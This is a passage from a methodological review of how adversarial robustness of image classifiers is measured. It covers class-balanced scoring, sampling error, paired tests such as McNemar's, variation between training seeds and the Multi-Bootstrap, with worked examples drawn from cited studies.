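Model D's survival rate is ten points higher only because its correct set contains fewer cats. Matching the models on clean accuracy would not have removed this difference, since both already score 60%. D does classify 60 more images correctly under attack, which gives it higher robust accuracy, but this lead comes from classifying more cars correctly before the attack.

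The imbalance can be much worse in practice. In *QShield*, Azimi, Prakash and colleagues (2026) audited a hybrid classifier that combines a convolutional network with a small simulated quantum circuit. The circuit's output always favours the first class, and during training the convolutional part came to rely on the circuit for that class. When the team tested the convolutional part alone on CIFAR-10, it correctly classified only 0.4% of aeroplanes, the first class. Its correct set would therefore contain about four of the 1,000 test aeroplanes.

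Azimi and colleagues compare models by robust accuracy because the denominator of the attack success rate differs between models. Robust accuracy also keeps the class proportions fixed, since it divides by all test images. But it also depends on clean accuracy, so a researcher who wants to know how hard correct answers are to overturn needs a different measure.

### Equal sampling and reweighting

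One remedy is to draw the same number of correctly classified images from every class, for every model. The images have to be drawn after filtering, or the filtering will upset the balance. Model D classifies only 180 cats correctly, so each model's test subset can include at most 180 cats and 180 cars. Both models then score 45% on average, but each subset leaves out 240 of the model's 600 correctly classified images.

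Reweighting keeps all the images. The researcher computes survival separately for each class and combines the results with weights that are the same for every model:

balanced score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K,

where s_k is survival in class k, K is the number of classes and the weights w_k add up to 1. Equal weights are 1/K each, which here gives ½ × 20% + ½ × 70% = 45% for both models. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, write an ordinary average in the same form, with each class weighted by its share of the images, n_k/N. After filtering, those shares differ between models, and that difference is the whole of D's apparent lead.

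Reweighting also needs no random draw. The average score over all possible equal samples is the same as the score from reweighting with equal weights, so sampling only adds noise. Sampling is still useful when attacks take a lot of compute, because it reduces the number of images to attack. Neither method works for a class in which a model gets nothing right, because the survival rate for that class is zero divided by zero.

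On a common correct set, both models are scored on the same images, so class proportions alone cannot create a gap between them. The proportions can still determine which model scores higher if one is more robust on cats and the other on cars.

### How much robustness differs between classes and groups

Class proportions matter mainly when robustness differs across classes. In an early statement of this problem, *Fairness Through Robustness*, Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2021) say that a classifier shows "robustness bias" if the members of some class or group lie significantly closer to or farther from its decision boundary than everyone else. An image's distance to the boundary is the size of the smallest change that alters the model's label. For a budget τ, they compute the share of correctly classified images that lie farther than τ from the boundary, and compare this share inside and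 outside the group.

Nanda and colleagues tested five common convolutional networks on five versions of image datasets, with a total of 151 classes and groups. Computing the exact distance is not feasible for such networks, so the researchers estimated it with two attacks. The attacks agreed on whether a class or group was more or less robust than the rest in 708 of 755 cases. On UTKFace, a collection of face photographs from which the networks predicted age, every network was less robust for people aged 40 to 60 and people labelled black. Robustness was higher for the youngest age class and people labelled Asian.

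Their summary score does not fully separate robustness from accuracy, though. It uses the share of *all* images in a group that are both correctly classified and farther than τ from the decision boundary. Summing this share over all τ in effect gives misclassified images a distance of zero, so some of the measured disadvantage may come from lower accuracy.

Differences between classes can be very large. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, report average and worst-class accuracy for adversarially trained networks, both on unaltered images and under AutoAttack:

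| Dataset and network | Clean: average | Clean: worst class | Robust: average | Robust: worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreAct ResNet-18 | 82.72% | 55.80% | 47.38% | 12.90% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 89.01% | 75.40% | 63.34% | 35.10% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, WRN-28-10 | 65.19% | 26.00% | 31.30% | 0.00% |

If the ResNet-18's worst class is the same before and after the attack, 23% of the correct answers in that class remain correct, compared with 57% across all classes, so the 20% assumed for cats above is not extreme. The zero on Tiny-ImageNet is weaker evidence because that test set has only 50 images in each of its 200 classes, and the lowest of 200 accuracies measured on small samples will be low partly by chance.

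The weak classes also tend to be the same from model to model. Shah and colleagues computed per-class scores for 17 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. Each score is a lower bound on the change needed to alter the label, calculated without an attack from the gap between the model's scores for the correct class and the runner-up. Cats scored lowest in 13 of the 17 models and dogs in the other four, so a filter that removes cats will usually make a model look more robust. Cars scored highest in ten. Shah and colleagues suggest that the images are the cause, since cats and dogs look alike and vehicles are distinctive.

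Shah and colleagues also find that the absolute gap between the best and worst class grows with the overall score, and they conclude that more robust models treat classes less equally. But in their figures, inequality relative to the average score is lower for the highest-scoring models than for the lowest-scoring ones. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all classes score the same, is between 0.105 and 0.142 for the five highest-scoring models and between 0.192 and 0.327 for the five lowest.

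An average can also hide large changes within classes. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with soft labels, which give the correct class a target probability below 100%. They first set the target at 80% for every class, then at 95% for hard classes and 65% for easy ones. Robust accuracy under PGD rose from 24.2% to 30.2% in the hardest class and from 30.9% to 39.1% in the next hardest, but the average over all classes rose only from 52.12% to 52.36%. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so the other eight must have lost an average of about 1.5 points.

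Attacks can also affect groups unequally. Rivas and Frank trained logistic regression models and small neural networks to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, without using sex as an input. They then used PGD to alter six numerical entries, such as age and weekly working hours. Before the attack, ordinarily trained models predicted high earnings for a larger share of men than women, with a gap of about 19 percentage points. The attack widened this gap by 4.91 points for logistic regression and 5.58 for the neural network, and the gap widened in all three training runs of each model. This does not by itself show that one sex's correct predictions are easier to overturn, because the gap compares how often men and women are predicted to be high earners, whether or not those predictions are correct.

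### An audit of balanced subsets drawn without a seed

Researchers who balance classes by sampling have to report which images they sampled, or at least the seed. Azimi and colleagues had not fixed a seed in their own benchmark, so they checked what effect this had. They had tested six models on each of three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), OrganAMNIST (CT images of 11 organs) and CIFAR-10. They balanced the test sets by cutting every class to the size of the smallest, which left 8,920 images for MNIST and 8,624 for OrganAMNIST. CIFAR-10 was already balanced.

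The audit measured the clean accuracy of the same trained models again, on the full test set and on 1,000 random balanced subsets. Of the 12 accuracies originally reported for MNIST and OrganAMNIST, eight fell outside the central 95% of accuracies on the random subsets. If the original subsets had been random draws, we would expect fewer than one to do so. Below, None, Linear, Star and Full refer to four ways of connecting the hybrid model's quantum circuit.

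| Dataset and model | Reported | Central 95% of random subsets | Distance outside, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.15% | 97.83–98.03% | 1.12 above |
| MNIST, fully connected network | 97.09% | 97.51–97.70% | 0.42 below |
| MNIST, hybrid None | 98.21% | 97.97–98.14% | 0.07 above |
| MNIST, hybrid Linear | 98.88% | 98.98–99.10% | 0.10 below |
| OrganAMNIST, hybrid None | 84.31% | 83.30–84.11% | 0.20 above |
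| OrganAMNIST, hybrid Linear | 87.94% | 84.85–85.64% | 2.30 above |
| OrganAMNIST, hybrid Star | 86.08% | 84.69–85.51% | 0.57 above |
| OrganAMNIST, hybrid Full | 85.85% | 84.18–85.06% | 0.79 above |

The missing seed can't plausibly explain the largest differences. On all 10,000 MNIST test images, the convolutional network scored 97.89%, or 211 errors. An accuracy of 99.15% on 8,920 images means about 76 errors, so the 1,080 images left out would have to contain the other 135. That would put nearly two thirds of the errors in about a ninth of the images. Something other than the choice of images must have differed between the two measurements. On CIFAR-10, where balancing removes nothing, the reported and repeated accuracies agreed to within 0.3 points, a difference that the hybrid models' random noise can explain.

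With a recorded seed, anyone could have rebuilt the original subsets and tested the models on the same images. Azimi and colleagues fixed the seed in their later experiments. The audit covers only clean accuracy, but an error in clean accuracy also affects the attack success rate, because clean accuracy determines how many correct predictions the attack has to change.

### Difficulty, rare classes and the choice of weights

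Two models' test subsets can contain the same number of cats and still differ in how hard those cats are. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) divides the classes of CIFAR-10 into five easy and five hard ones, but treats hard examples separately because classes differ in their mix of easy and hard images. Suppose 30% of easy cats and 5% of hard cats survive an attack on either of two models. If one model's correctly classified cats are all easy and a third of the other's are hard, their survival rates for cats are 30% and 21.7%, and no class weight can remove that gap. Scoring both models on the common correct set and then reweighting its classes does remove it, because both models are then scored on the same cats.

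Rare classes limit the size of a balanced subset. In the dataset of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues in which two of the ten classes supply about half of the 17,411 images, the other eight average 1,100 each, so a balanced subset can have at most 11,000 images. Keeping only correctly classified images lowers the limit further. The Tiny-ImageNet network in the table of worst-class results is right on about 6,500 of 10,000 images, but on only 13 of the 50 in its worst class. A balanced sample from its correct set could contain at most 13 images from each of the 200 classes, or 2,600 in total. For the convolutional part of the hybrid model on CIFAR-10, the limit would be about 40, because it classifies only about four aeroplanes correctly. Reweighting the classes equally would keep the other images, but those few aeroplanes would then determine a tenth of the score.

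A balanced subset can also be too small to measure accuracy reliably for single classes. With five images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the average accuracy would rest on 5,000 images, but the accuracy for any one class could only be a multiple of 20%. Population groups have the same problem when the data show few different people. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) measured how often altered photographs of one celebrity made AI models identify another. The highest success rate in any pairing that involved black celebrities was 29%, against 62% among white celebrities. Each of these groups had only three people, and the paper warns that its racial groups are too small for meaningful conclusions, a problem that more photographs of the same people would not solve.

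Equal weighting is also a choice, and it can change which model scores higher. On the full OrganAMNIST test set, the hybrid None was more accurate than the hybrid Full, at 86.15% against 84.90%. On the random balanced subsets, the order reversed, with a central range of 83.30–84.11% for None and 84.18–85.06% for Full. Relative to Full, None must therefore do better on the common organs than on the rare ones. A hospital that sees organs in the same proportions as the full test set would get more correct answers from None, while a researcher who wants every organ to count equally would prefer Full.

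The same choice affects comparisons of robustness. Jin and colleagues started from an adversarially trained network with 56.18% robust accuracy on average and 25.80% in its worst class, and fine-tuned it to protect weak classes. The average fell to 54.49%, but the worst class rose to 37.60%. If both networks have the same worst class, the fine-tuned network has the higher average robust accuracy on any test set where that class makes up more than about 21% of the images and the other nine are equally represented. If an attacker can choose which class to attack, worst-class accuracy is more informative than an average over the test set, because the attacker will pick the worst class however rare it is there.

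## How many images, and which ones

A robustness score would change slightly if the researcher attacked a different sample of images. This sampling error depends mainly on the number of images and, when researchers compare two models, also on whether they attacked both on the same images. Using more images does not remove the variation between training runs, because a network retrained with a different seed can be more or less robust than the first.

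### Why researchers attack only some of the images

Classifying an image takes one pass through the network, while a strong attack takes many. Croce and colleagues timed AutoAttack on a single V100 graphics processor at 11.8 hours for one CIFAR-10 network under the ℓ∞ budget and 15.1 hours for another under the ℓ2 budget. AutoAttack took only 1.6 hours on a small ImageNet network, partly because the network was not very robust and the attack could drop many images early. The ImageNet validation set, which researchers normally use as the test set, has 50,000 images. Croce and colleagues considered that too many for slow attacks, so RobustBench's ImageNet scores come from a fixed set of 5,000 images that they drew at random and listed publicly.

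Some defences make attacks even slower. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) tests a defence that adds noise to each image, then removes it with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, before classification. Each step of an attack on this defence usually takes 50 to 150 network evaluations, so the study used 512 images. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) tests a different defence, using 128 images for quick evaluations and 1,024 for detailed ones, which take several hours on an A100 processor. Most ImageNet studies of adversarial attacks use a subset, according to Ozbulak and colleagues, and 1,000 images seems to be the most common size.

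Some researchers select images at fixed intervals instead of at random. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) follows earlier work in taking every 20th CIFAR-10 test image and every 100th ImageNet validation image, which gives 500 of each. This is harmless if the images are in random order, as they are in CIFAR-10 according to *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023). But if the ImageNet images are sorted by class, with 50 to a class, taking every 100th image gives one from each of 500 classes and none from the other 500. A random draw avoids this, but the researcher has to record the seed, as the audit by Azimi and colleagues showed.

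Attacking a small sample of images can also be enough to estimate robustness on the whole test set. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) attacks 500 random images and finds the threshold for the gap between the two highest class scores that best separates robust images from fragile ones. It then counts the correctly classified images in the whole test set whose gap is above that threshold. The estimates came close to AutoAttack's results for the models in the study, but the method works only if the score gap reliably tracks an image's distance from the decision boundary.

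### Sampling error

Suppose that a model withstands the attack on a share p of all the images it could face. Score each sampled image 1 if the model classifies it correctly before and after the attack, and 0 otherwise. The variance of one such score is p(1 − p). Variances of independent draws add up, so the average of n scores has variance p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this is the standard error:

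SE = √( p(1 − p)/n ).

For a reasonably large sample, about 95% of random draws give an average within 1.96 standard errors of p. The table shows this margin in percentage points.

| Images | Margin if p is 50% | Margin if p is 10% or 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 8.7 | 5.2 |
| 327 | 5.4 | 3.3 |
| 512 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 5,000 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many images. The 327 in the table is the size of the common correct set that Su and colleagues used for their 18 models. For any filtered score, n is the number of images left after filtering. If a model classifies 600 of 1,000 images correctly and the attack succeeds on half of those 600, the margin on the attack success rate is 4.0 points, instead of the 3.1 points it would be with n = 1,000.

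Even accuracy measured on the full CIFAR-10 test set has a margin of error, because the 10,000 images are a sample of the photographs that its makers could have collected. Researchers can ignore this margin only if their claims are limited to those 10,000 images.

The formula fails for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. If an attack fails on all 50 images, the formula gives a standard error of zero, although the attack could easily succeed on a few percent of new images. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, show that error bars of this kind are usually far too small for language-model tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, and they recommend other methods. One alternative is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which uses exact binomial probabilities. For zero successes in 50 attempts, it puts the attack's true success rate below 5.8% with 95% confidence. *ARMOR++*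 (2026), a study of attacks on deepfake detectors, uses this bound to give a worst-case estimate of a detector's reliability.

The images also have to be independent draws. Ten photographs of one person provide less information than photographs of ten people, because a model that fails on one photograph of a person will often fail on the others. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual correction for questions about a shared passage, which adds the correlation within each group to the error. Repeated attacks on one image are not independent either. *ARMOR++* ran each attack with three seeds on 713 images, took the majority result for each image, and calculated its intervals from those 713 outcomes instead of 2,139.

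### Comparing two models on the same images

If a sample happens to contain many fragile images, the scores of both models fall, and the difference between them changes much less. For two scores Â and B̂,

Var(Â − B̂) = Var(Â) + Var(B̂) − 2 Cov(Â, B̂).

The covariance is zero if each model gets its own random sample. It is positive if both models face the same images and tend to withstand attacks on the same ones. Suppose that two models face the same 1,000 images with these results:

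| | B withstands the attack | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A withstands the attack | 450 | 60 |
| A does not | 40 | 450 |

A's robust accuracy is 51% and B's is 49%. With b = 60 images that only A withstands and c = 40 that only B withstands, the standard error of the difference is

√( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n = √99.6 / 1,000,

or about 1.0 point. With a separate sample of 1,000 images for each model it would be about 2.2 points, and reducing that to 1.0 would take about 5,000 images per model. The gain depends on how often the models agree. If A alone withstood the attack on 260 images and B alone on 240, the difference would still be two points, but its standard error would be 2.2, and using the same images would have gained nothing.

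McNemar's test uses only the images on which the two models differ. If the models were equally robust, each of these 100 images would be as likely to favour A as B. A split at least as uneven as 60 to 40, in either direction, would then have a probability of 5.7%. A common approximation uses (b − c)²/(b + c), which is 4.0 here, and gives a probability of 4.6%. The two figures fall on either side of the conventional 5% threshold, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on that threshold. The result is moderate evidence that A is more robust.

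The test also gives little support to the seven-image lead of XCiT-S12 over WRN-50-2 under AutoAttack, described in the first section. A lead of seven is significant at the 5% level only if the two networks differ on nine images or fewer, for example if XCiT-S12 alone is correct on eight and WRN-50-2 alone on one. Two networks with such different designs almost certainly differ on many more of the 1,000 images.

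McNemar's test needs a result from both models for every image. It therefore works for robust accuracy on all images and for attack success on the common correct set, whose images are easier than average, but not for attack success on two different correct sets. For perturbation distances, the researcher subtracts one model's distance from the other's for each image, then divides the standard deviation of these differences by √n to get the standard error. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes software for language-model tests that includes this formula and the one for separate samples. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) generally recommends comparing models on the same questions because it makes a test more sensitive with no drawback.

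Comparing many models also makes false alarms more likely. If 12 independent comparisons each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 46%. *ARMOR++* makes 12 comparisons with McNemar's test and applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence from each. *Spatial-IQ* (2026), which tests models on spatial tasks such as counting objects, combines McNemar's test with a more lenient correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences reported. Su and colleagues' 18 models form 153 pairs, so if all the models were equally robust, we would expect seven or eight false alarms from uncorrected tests with a 5% chance each.

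### How much random subsets differ

Ozbulak and colleagues measured how much the choice of images matters on ImageNet. They used five convolutional networks (AlexNet, SqueezeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) and two transformers (ViT-B and ViT-L). All seven models correctly classify the same 19,025 images, which make up 38% of the validation set. For each image, they computed an attack on each model in turn and checked whether the altered image also fooled the other six, so an image can transfer up to 42 times per attack method.

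The three attack methods were PGD, a variant of PGD with momentum, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a small ℓ2 change. Together they produced 825,005 altered images that fooled a model other than the one attacked, and 535,775 of these came from the momentum method. The ℓ∞ limit was 38/255, more than nine times RobustBench's limit for ImageNet.

The study calls 9,615 of the images fragile because ordinary noise or a contrast change within the same limit altered at least one model's label. The table compares how often PGD attacks transferred on these images and on the remaining 9,410.

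| Attack computed on | Tested on | Fragile images | Other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | SqueezeNet | 75% | 24% |
| ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 51% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | AlexNet | 43% | 6% |
| ViT-L | ViT-B | 81% | 53% |

Images that transferred more often also needed smaller changes. The correlation between an image's number of transfers and the smallest change that produced a transfer was −0.67 in the ℓ2 norm and −0.61 in the ℓ∞ norm.

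Ozbulak and colleagues then drew 1,000 of the 19,025 images at random, calculated the transfer rates, and repeated this 10,000 times. Across the draws, the transfer rate varied by up to 12.5 percentage points, the average ℓ2 change by up to 1.01, and the average ℓ∞ change by up to 0.03, or about 8/255. They conclude that studies can reach conflicting results even with random sampling.

The 12.5-point gap is between the highest and lowest of 10,000 random draws, and sampling error alone would produce a gap of about 12 points at a rate near 50%. Two studies that each draw one random sample will usually differ by much less. By the same calculation, half of all pairs of draws would differ by less than 1.5 points.

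The large differences in the table matter more when the sample is not random. In a random draw of 1,000 images, the share of fragile images will nearly always be between 47% and 54%, which shifts the transfer rate from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 by about one point either way. If a filter kept only fragile images, the rate would be 51%, and if it kept only the others, the rate would be 15%.

The study also tries to reduce the spread by dropping images for which the ratio of a model's second-highest class probability to its highest is very high or very low. The gap between the extreme draws fell from 12.5 points to 7.6. But the result may not be more accurate for the original images, because this removes some of the easiest and hardest ones to attack. Some of the reduction may also come from the smaller pool, since two draws of 1,000 from a smaller pool share more images. If the ratio comes from the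 models being compared, this selection has the same weakness as filtering on their answers.

All these results concern attacks that transfer between undefended models. Ozbulak and colleagues leave defended models to future work, so it's unclear whether the same images would be fragile for those models.

### A 512-image subset checked against larger ones

Nie and colleagues tested their defence and its baselines on the same 512 images, and compared the baselines' scores with those on RobustBench. They report 25 comparisons, 21 on CIFAR-10 and four on ImageNet. In 16 of the 25, the two scores differ by less than 1.5 points. The largest difference on ImageNet was for a ResNet-50, which scored 34.96% on RobustBench and 37.89% on the subset. On CIFAR-10, the largest difference was between 56.17% on RobustBench and 59.18% on the subset.

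This is expected with a sample of 512 images, where the margin of error for scores between 30% and 60% is about four points. Nie and colleagues describe the RobustBench figures as scores on the whole test set, but the ImageNet figures come from RobustBench's own sample of 5,000 images, so that comparison is between a sample of 512 and a sample of 5,000.

They also write that the relative performance of the methods stays the same. This is true of large differences, but several pairs with close results swap ranks. Three examples are below, with each network named after the first author of its paper. The networks in each pair are similar in size.

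| Pair and budget | RobustBench | 512 images |
|---|---|---|
| Rony and Ding, ℓ2 | 66.44% and 66.09% | 66.41% and 67.77% |
| Gowal and Rebuffi, ℓ2 | 80.53% and 80.42% | 79.88% and 80.86% |
| Rebuffi and Wu, ℓ∞ | 60.75% and 60.04% | 61.72% and 62.11% |

The original leads were between 0.1 and 0.7 points, too small for 512 images to confirm or refute.

Nie and colleagues were still right to retest the baselines on their subset, because it was slightly easier than the full test set for ten of the 11 CIFAR-10 networks under the ℓ∞ budget, by 1.2 points on average over all 11. With one network size, their defence scored 70.64%, against 65.24% for the best comparable baseline on the same images. Using that baseline's RobustBench score of 63.44% instead would have widened the lead from 5.4 to 7.2 points only because of the choice of images. For two ImageNet baselines, however, they copied scores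 from another paper. One of these comparisons gives their largest ImageNet improvement, 43.18% against 35.50%. This 7.7-point lead is well above the 4.3-point margin of error of the 512-image score, but its size is less certain than if both models had been tested on the same images.

### More images do not replace more seeds

The standard error for two networks measures only how much their results would vary on new images. A researcher who wants to know whether one design is more robust than another also has to consider how much retraining both networks would change the results.

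Retraining a network with a new seed usually matters little for clean accuracy. Jordan trained 60,000 copies of a small network on CIFAR-10, changing only the seed. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best copy beat the worst by 1.4 points. But the quarter of copies that scored best on one half of the test set beat the average copy by only 0.02 points on the other half. Jordan estimates that the standard deviation would be 0.033 points on an unlimited supply of new images, so nearly all of the variation came from the limited size of the test set rather than from real differences between the copies.

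This does not hold for test images drawn from a different distribution than the training images. For 1,000 copies of an ImageNet network, Jordan estimates a real standard deviation in accuracy of 0.034 points on ordinary validation images but 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, a shifted test set. Attacked images also differ from ordinary training images, so robustness may well vary more between seeds than clean accuracy does.

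Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST with different seeds, stopping each once it reached 99.4% test accuracy. They then ran a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no change to an image within a given budget can alter its label, on the first 100 test images. Clean accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points across the networks, but the share of images with a proof at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.007 averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points.

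If the networks were equally robust and their scores differed only by independent chance on each image, the standard deviation would be at most about 5 points. The observed value is larger, so the networks do differ in robustness. Their scores on the first 50 images also correlated with their scores on the last 50 at 0.966 or higher at every budget tested, so using more test images would not have made the ten networks look alike.

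The standard deviation of 28.9 points depends partly on the choice of budget, though. The average share of images with a proof falls from 81.6% at a budget of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so 28.9 points corresponds to a difference of only about 0.001 in the size of the change that a network can withstand. The verifier also had a limit of five minutes per image, so it may have failed to prove robustness on some images where a network is robust.

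The results were less pronounced for networks that detect frost in images of Mars. At five of the six budgets, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points, close to what independent chance would produce on 100 images, and the correlation between the two halves was as low as 0.311. Le and Cao conclude that more test data is unlikely to reduce the variation between seeds. The MNIST results support this well, but for the Mars networks at those budgets, much of the variation may come from having only 100 images.

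Networks trained to resist attacks can vary much less between seeds. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) trained networks with four methods, three times each, and attacked them by changing only a few pixels. Average robust accuracy was between 61.2% and 65.5%, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.7 points between seeds. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but the difference from MNIST is large enough that researchers need to measure seed variation for their own networks.

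Repeating the attack with a new seed doesn't show how much robust accuracy would change if the network were retrained. When Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack four times on each of four networks, the standard deviation in robust accuracy was below 0.02 points, so the attack gives stable results on a given network. Scores can still vary widely between training runs. In *Projected Distillation* (2026), three language models trained by the same method with different seeds scored 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on a set of mathematics problems, while generating new answers from a single trained model typically changed its scores by only about 0.6 points on large test sets.

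The two sources of error can be combined in one formula. Suppose that a researcher trains s networks of each design and tests them all on the same n images. If true robust accuracy varies between seeds with standard deviation σ, then roughly

SE = √( 2σ²/s + v/n ),

where v is the variance, from image to image, of the difference between the designs. Take σ as 1 point, and suppose that the images contribute an error of 1 point at n = 1,000, as in the McNemar example. For simplicity, the table ignores the fact that averaging over several networks also reduces v somewhat.

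| Networks per design | 1,000 images | 10,000 images | Unlimited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.73 | 1.45 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 1.18 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 1.05 | 0.45 | 0.32 |

With one network per design, the standard error can't fall below 1.41 points, however many images the researcher attacks. Attacking 10,000 images per design would give a standard error of 1.45 points with one network, or 1.10 points with ten networks and 1,000 images for each. The second option would require training nine more networks per design.

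With one seed per design, σ also can't be estimated directly. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026), a study of 16 training configurations for small language models, first estimated the noise from the spread of its measured effects, assuming that most of the true effects were zero. This gave a standard error of 0.0102 in the study's unit of loss. In repeated runs, the standard error of an effect measured with one seed was only about 0.0018, so the first estimate was more than five times too large and could have hidden real effects.

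### Resampling seeds and images together

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, propose a way to estimate both errors at once without the formula. Their method, the Multi-Bootstrap, extends the ordinary bootstrap, which imitates the drawing of new samples by drawing repeatedly from the existing one. They developed it for language models, but it needs only a table of results with a row for each network and a column for each test item. For two designs of image classifier it would work like this:

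1. From the s networks of each design, draw s at random with replacement, so that some networks appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Draw n images with replacement, and use this same list of images for every network.
3. Average the scores for each design over the drawn networks and images, and subtract one average from the other.
4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is an approximate confidence interval for the true difference.

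If each network of one design has a counterpart in the other design that started from the same trained network, the researcher should draw each pair together in step 1 to remove the variation they share. Networks with different architectures usually have no such counterparts, in which case the researcher should draw from each design separately.

Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT, a language model, using 25 copies of the model for each method. They measured the correlation between the model's treatment of 60 occupations and the actual share of women or men in them, which was 0.256 for the first method and 0.192 for the second. Resampling only the seeds gave a p-value of 0.005, which looks like strong evidence for the second method. But the p-value was 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations and 0.132 when they resampled both. A researcher who considered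 only the seeds would have been far too confident, even with 25 copies.

The method is less reliable with few seeds, because its mathematical justification assumes many. With three networks per design, one draw in nine picks the same network three times, and the estimated variation between seeds is on average about 18% too small. Reporting the result for each seed as well is then worthwhile.

Recent guidance on testing language models makes similar points, and much of it builds on the basic formulas in Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small, which would make the true errors 1.7 to 2.5 times those reported. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026)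 criticises benchmarks that repeat a test on the same questions and report only the variation between repeats, because this leaves out the error from the choice of questions. The same problem arises with images. For Jordan's networks, the standard deviation between seeds on the fixed CIFAR-10 test set was 0.15 points, but the standard error from the choice of 10,000 images, at an accuracy of 94.4%, is 0.23 points.

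An error bar is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states what varied. A conference checklist reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) calls for papers to state this and whether the bar shows a standard deviation or a standard error. For three seeds, the standard deviation is about 1.7 times the standard error of the mean, so confusing the two can change whether a difference looks convincing.

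### Other datasets

Testing more CIFAR-10 images or seeds cannot show whether a result holds on ImageNet. Ozbulak and colleagues cite Carlini and Wagner's finding that most defences proposed for MNIST did not work on CIFAR images, and testing on more MNIST digits would not have revealed this.

A researcher who wants a general conclusion has to repeat the comparison on other datasets, and each dataset then counts as one observation. If neither design were better in general, and each were equally likely to win on any dataset, the chance that one design would win on all five datasets in a study would be 2/32, or 6.3%. With six datasets, the chance of a clean sweep would be 3.1%. This calculation is optimistic because it treats the datasets as independent random draws, whereas researchers usually choose familiar ones, several of which contain similar kinds of photograph. It is therefore better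 to report each dataset separately than to average over all the images. In a pooled average, 10,000 images from one dataset would outweigh 500 from another, and the small standard error would not apply to datasets outside the study.

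## Holding model accuracy fixed while something else varies

Two networks tested with the same attack on the same images can still differ in clean accuracy. Accuracy matching removes all or nearly all of this difference. A researcher can stop training the more accurate model early, vary the design only within a range where accuracy barely changes, or choose a task on which every model is almost always right. Dividing each model's robustness by its accuracy adjusts the scores but leaves the models' accuracies unmatched.

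### Comparing each model at its best

The usual alternative to matching is to tune each kind of model for the highest clean accuracy it can reach, and then attack that version. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, follow this convention when they compare neural networks with kernel machines. "Kernel" here does not mean the window of weights in a convolutional layer. It means a function K(x, z) that measures how similar two inputs are. A kernel machine scores an image x by its similarity to each of the n training images,

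f(x) = α₁K(x, x₁) + α₂K(x, x₂) + … + αₙK(x, xₙ),

and training sets the weights α.

Yadav and colleagues trained each type of kernel machine with many combinations of settings and kept the version with the highest accuracy on validation images. Kernel logistic regression had lower clean accuracy than almost all the other models but was one of the most robust. On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, its accuracy under an ℓ∞ budget of 40/255 was 73.4%, compared with 28.0% for a small convolutional network that the team had trained on attacked images.

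Kernel logistic regression has lower clean accuracy than the neural network but higher accuracy under attack, so it must have lost a smaller share of its correct answers. Its low clean accuracy could still partly explain this lead, because some settings raise robustness but lower accuracy. In the same study, a very strong penalty on complex functions did this to kernel machines. If such a tradeoff explains the lead, a neural network with equally low clean accuracy might be just as hard to attack. Comparing the two models at equal clean accuracy would test this.

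The best accuracy found for a model also depends on how many settings the researcher tries. Yadav and colleagues searched 40 combinations of settings for kernel ridge regression and 56 for kernel support vector machines, but only 20 for kernel logistic regression. A wider search for kernel logistic regression might have narrowed its accuracy gap.

The study also measures perturbation distance on 388 images of clothing that every model classified correctly. For the median image, fooling kernel logistic regression took a larger change than fooling the adversarially trained networks. This test uses the same images for every model, but the models still differ in overall accuracy.

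### Stopping a ResNet near 80%

Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, used early stopping to match the accuracy of two very different architectures. They wanted to know why perturbations that fool convolutional networks tend to be fine-grained. Any perturbation is a sum of wave patterns, which range from low frequencies that change slowly across the image to high frequencies that change from one pixel to the next. A perturbation's spectrum shows how much of its energy, the sum of its squared values, lies at each frequency. The team hypothesized that small convolutional windows make a network rely more on high-frequency patterns, which attacks then exploit.

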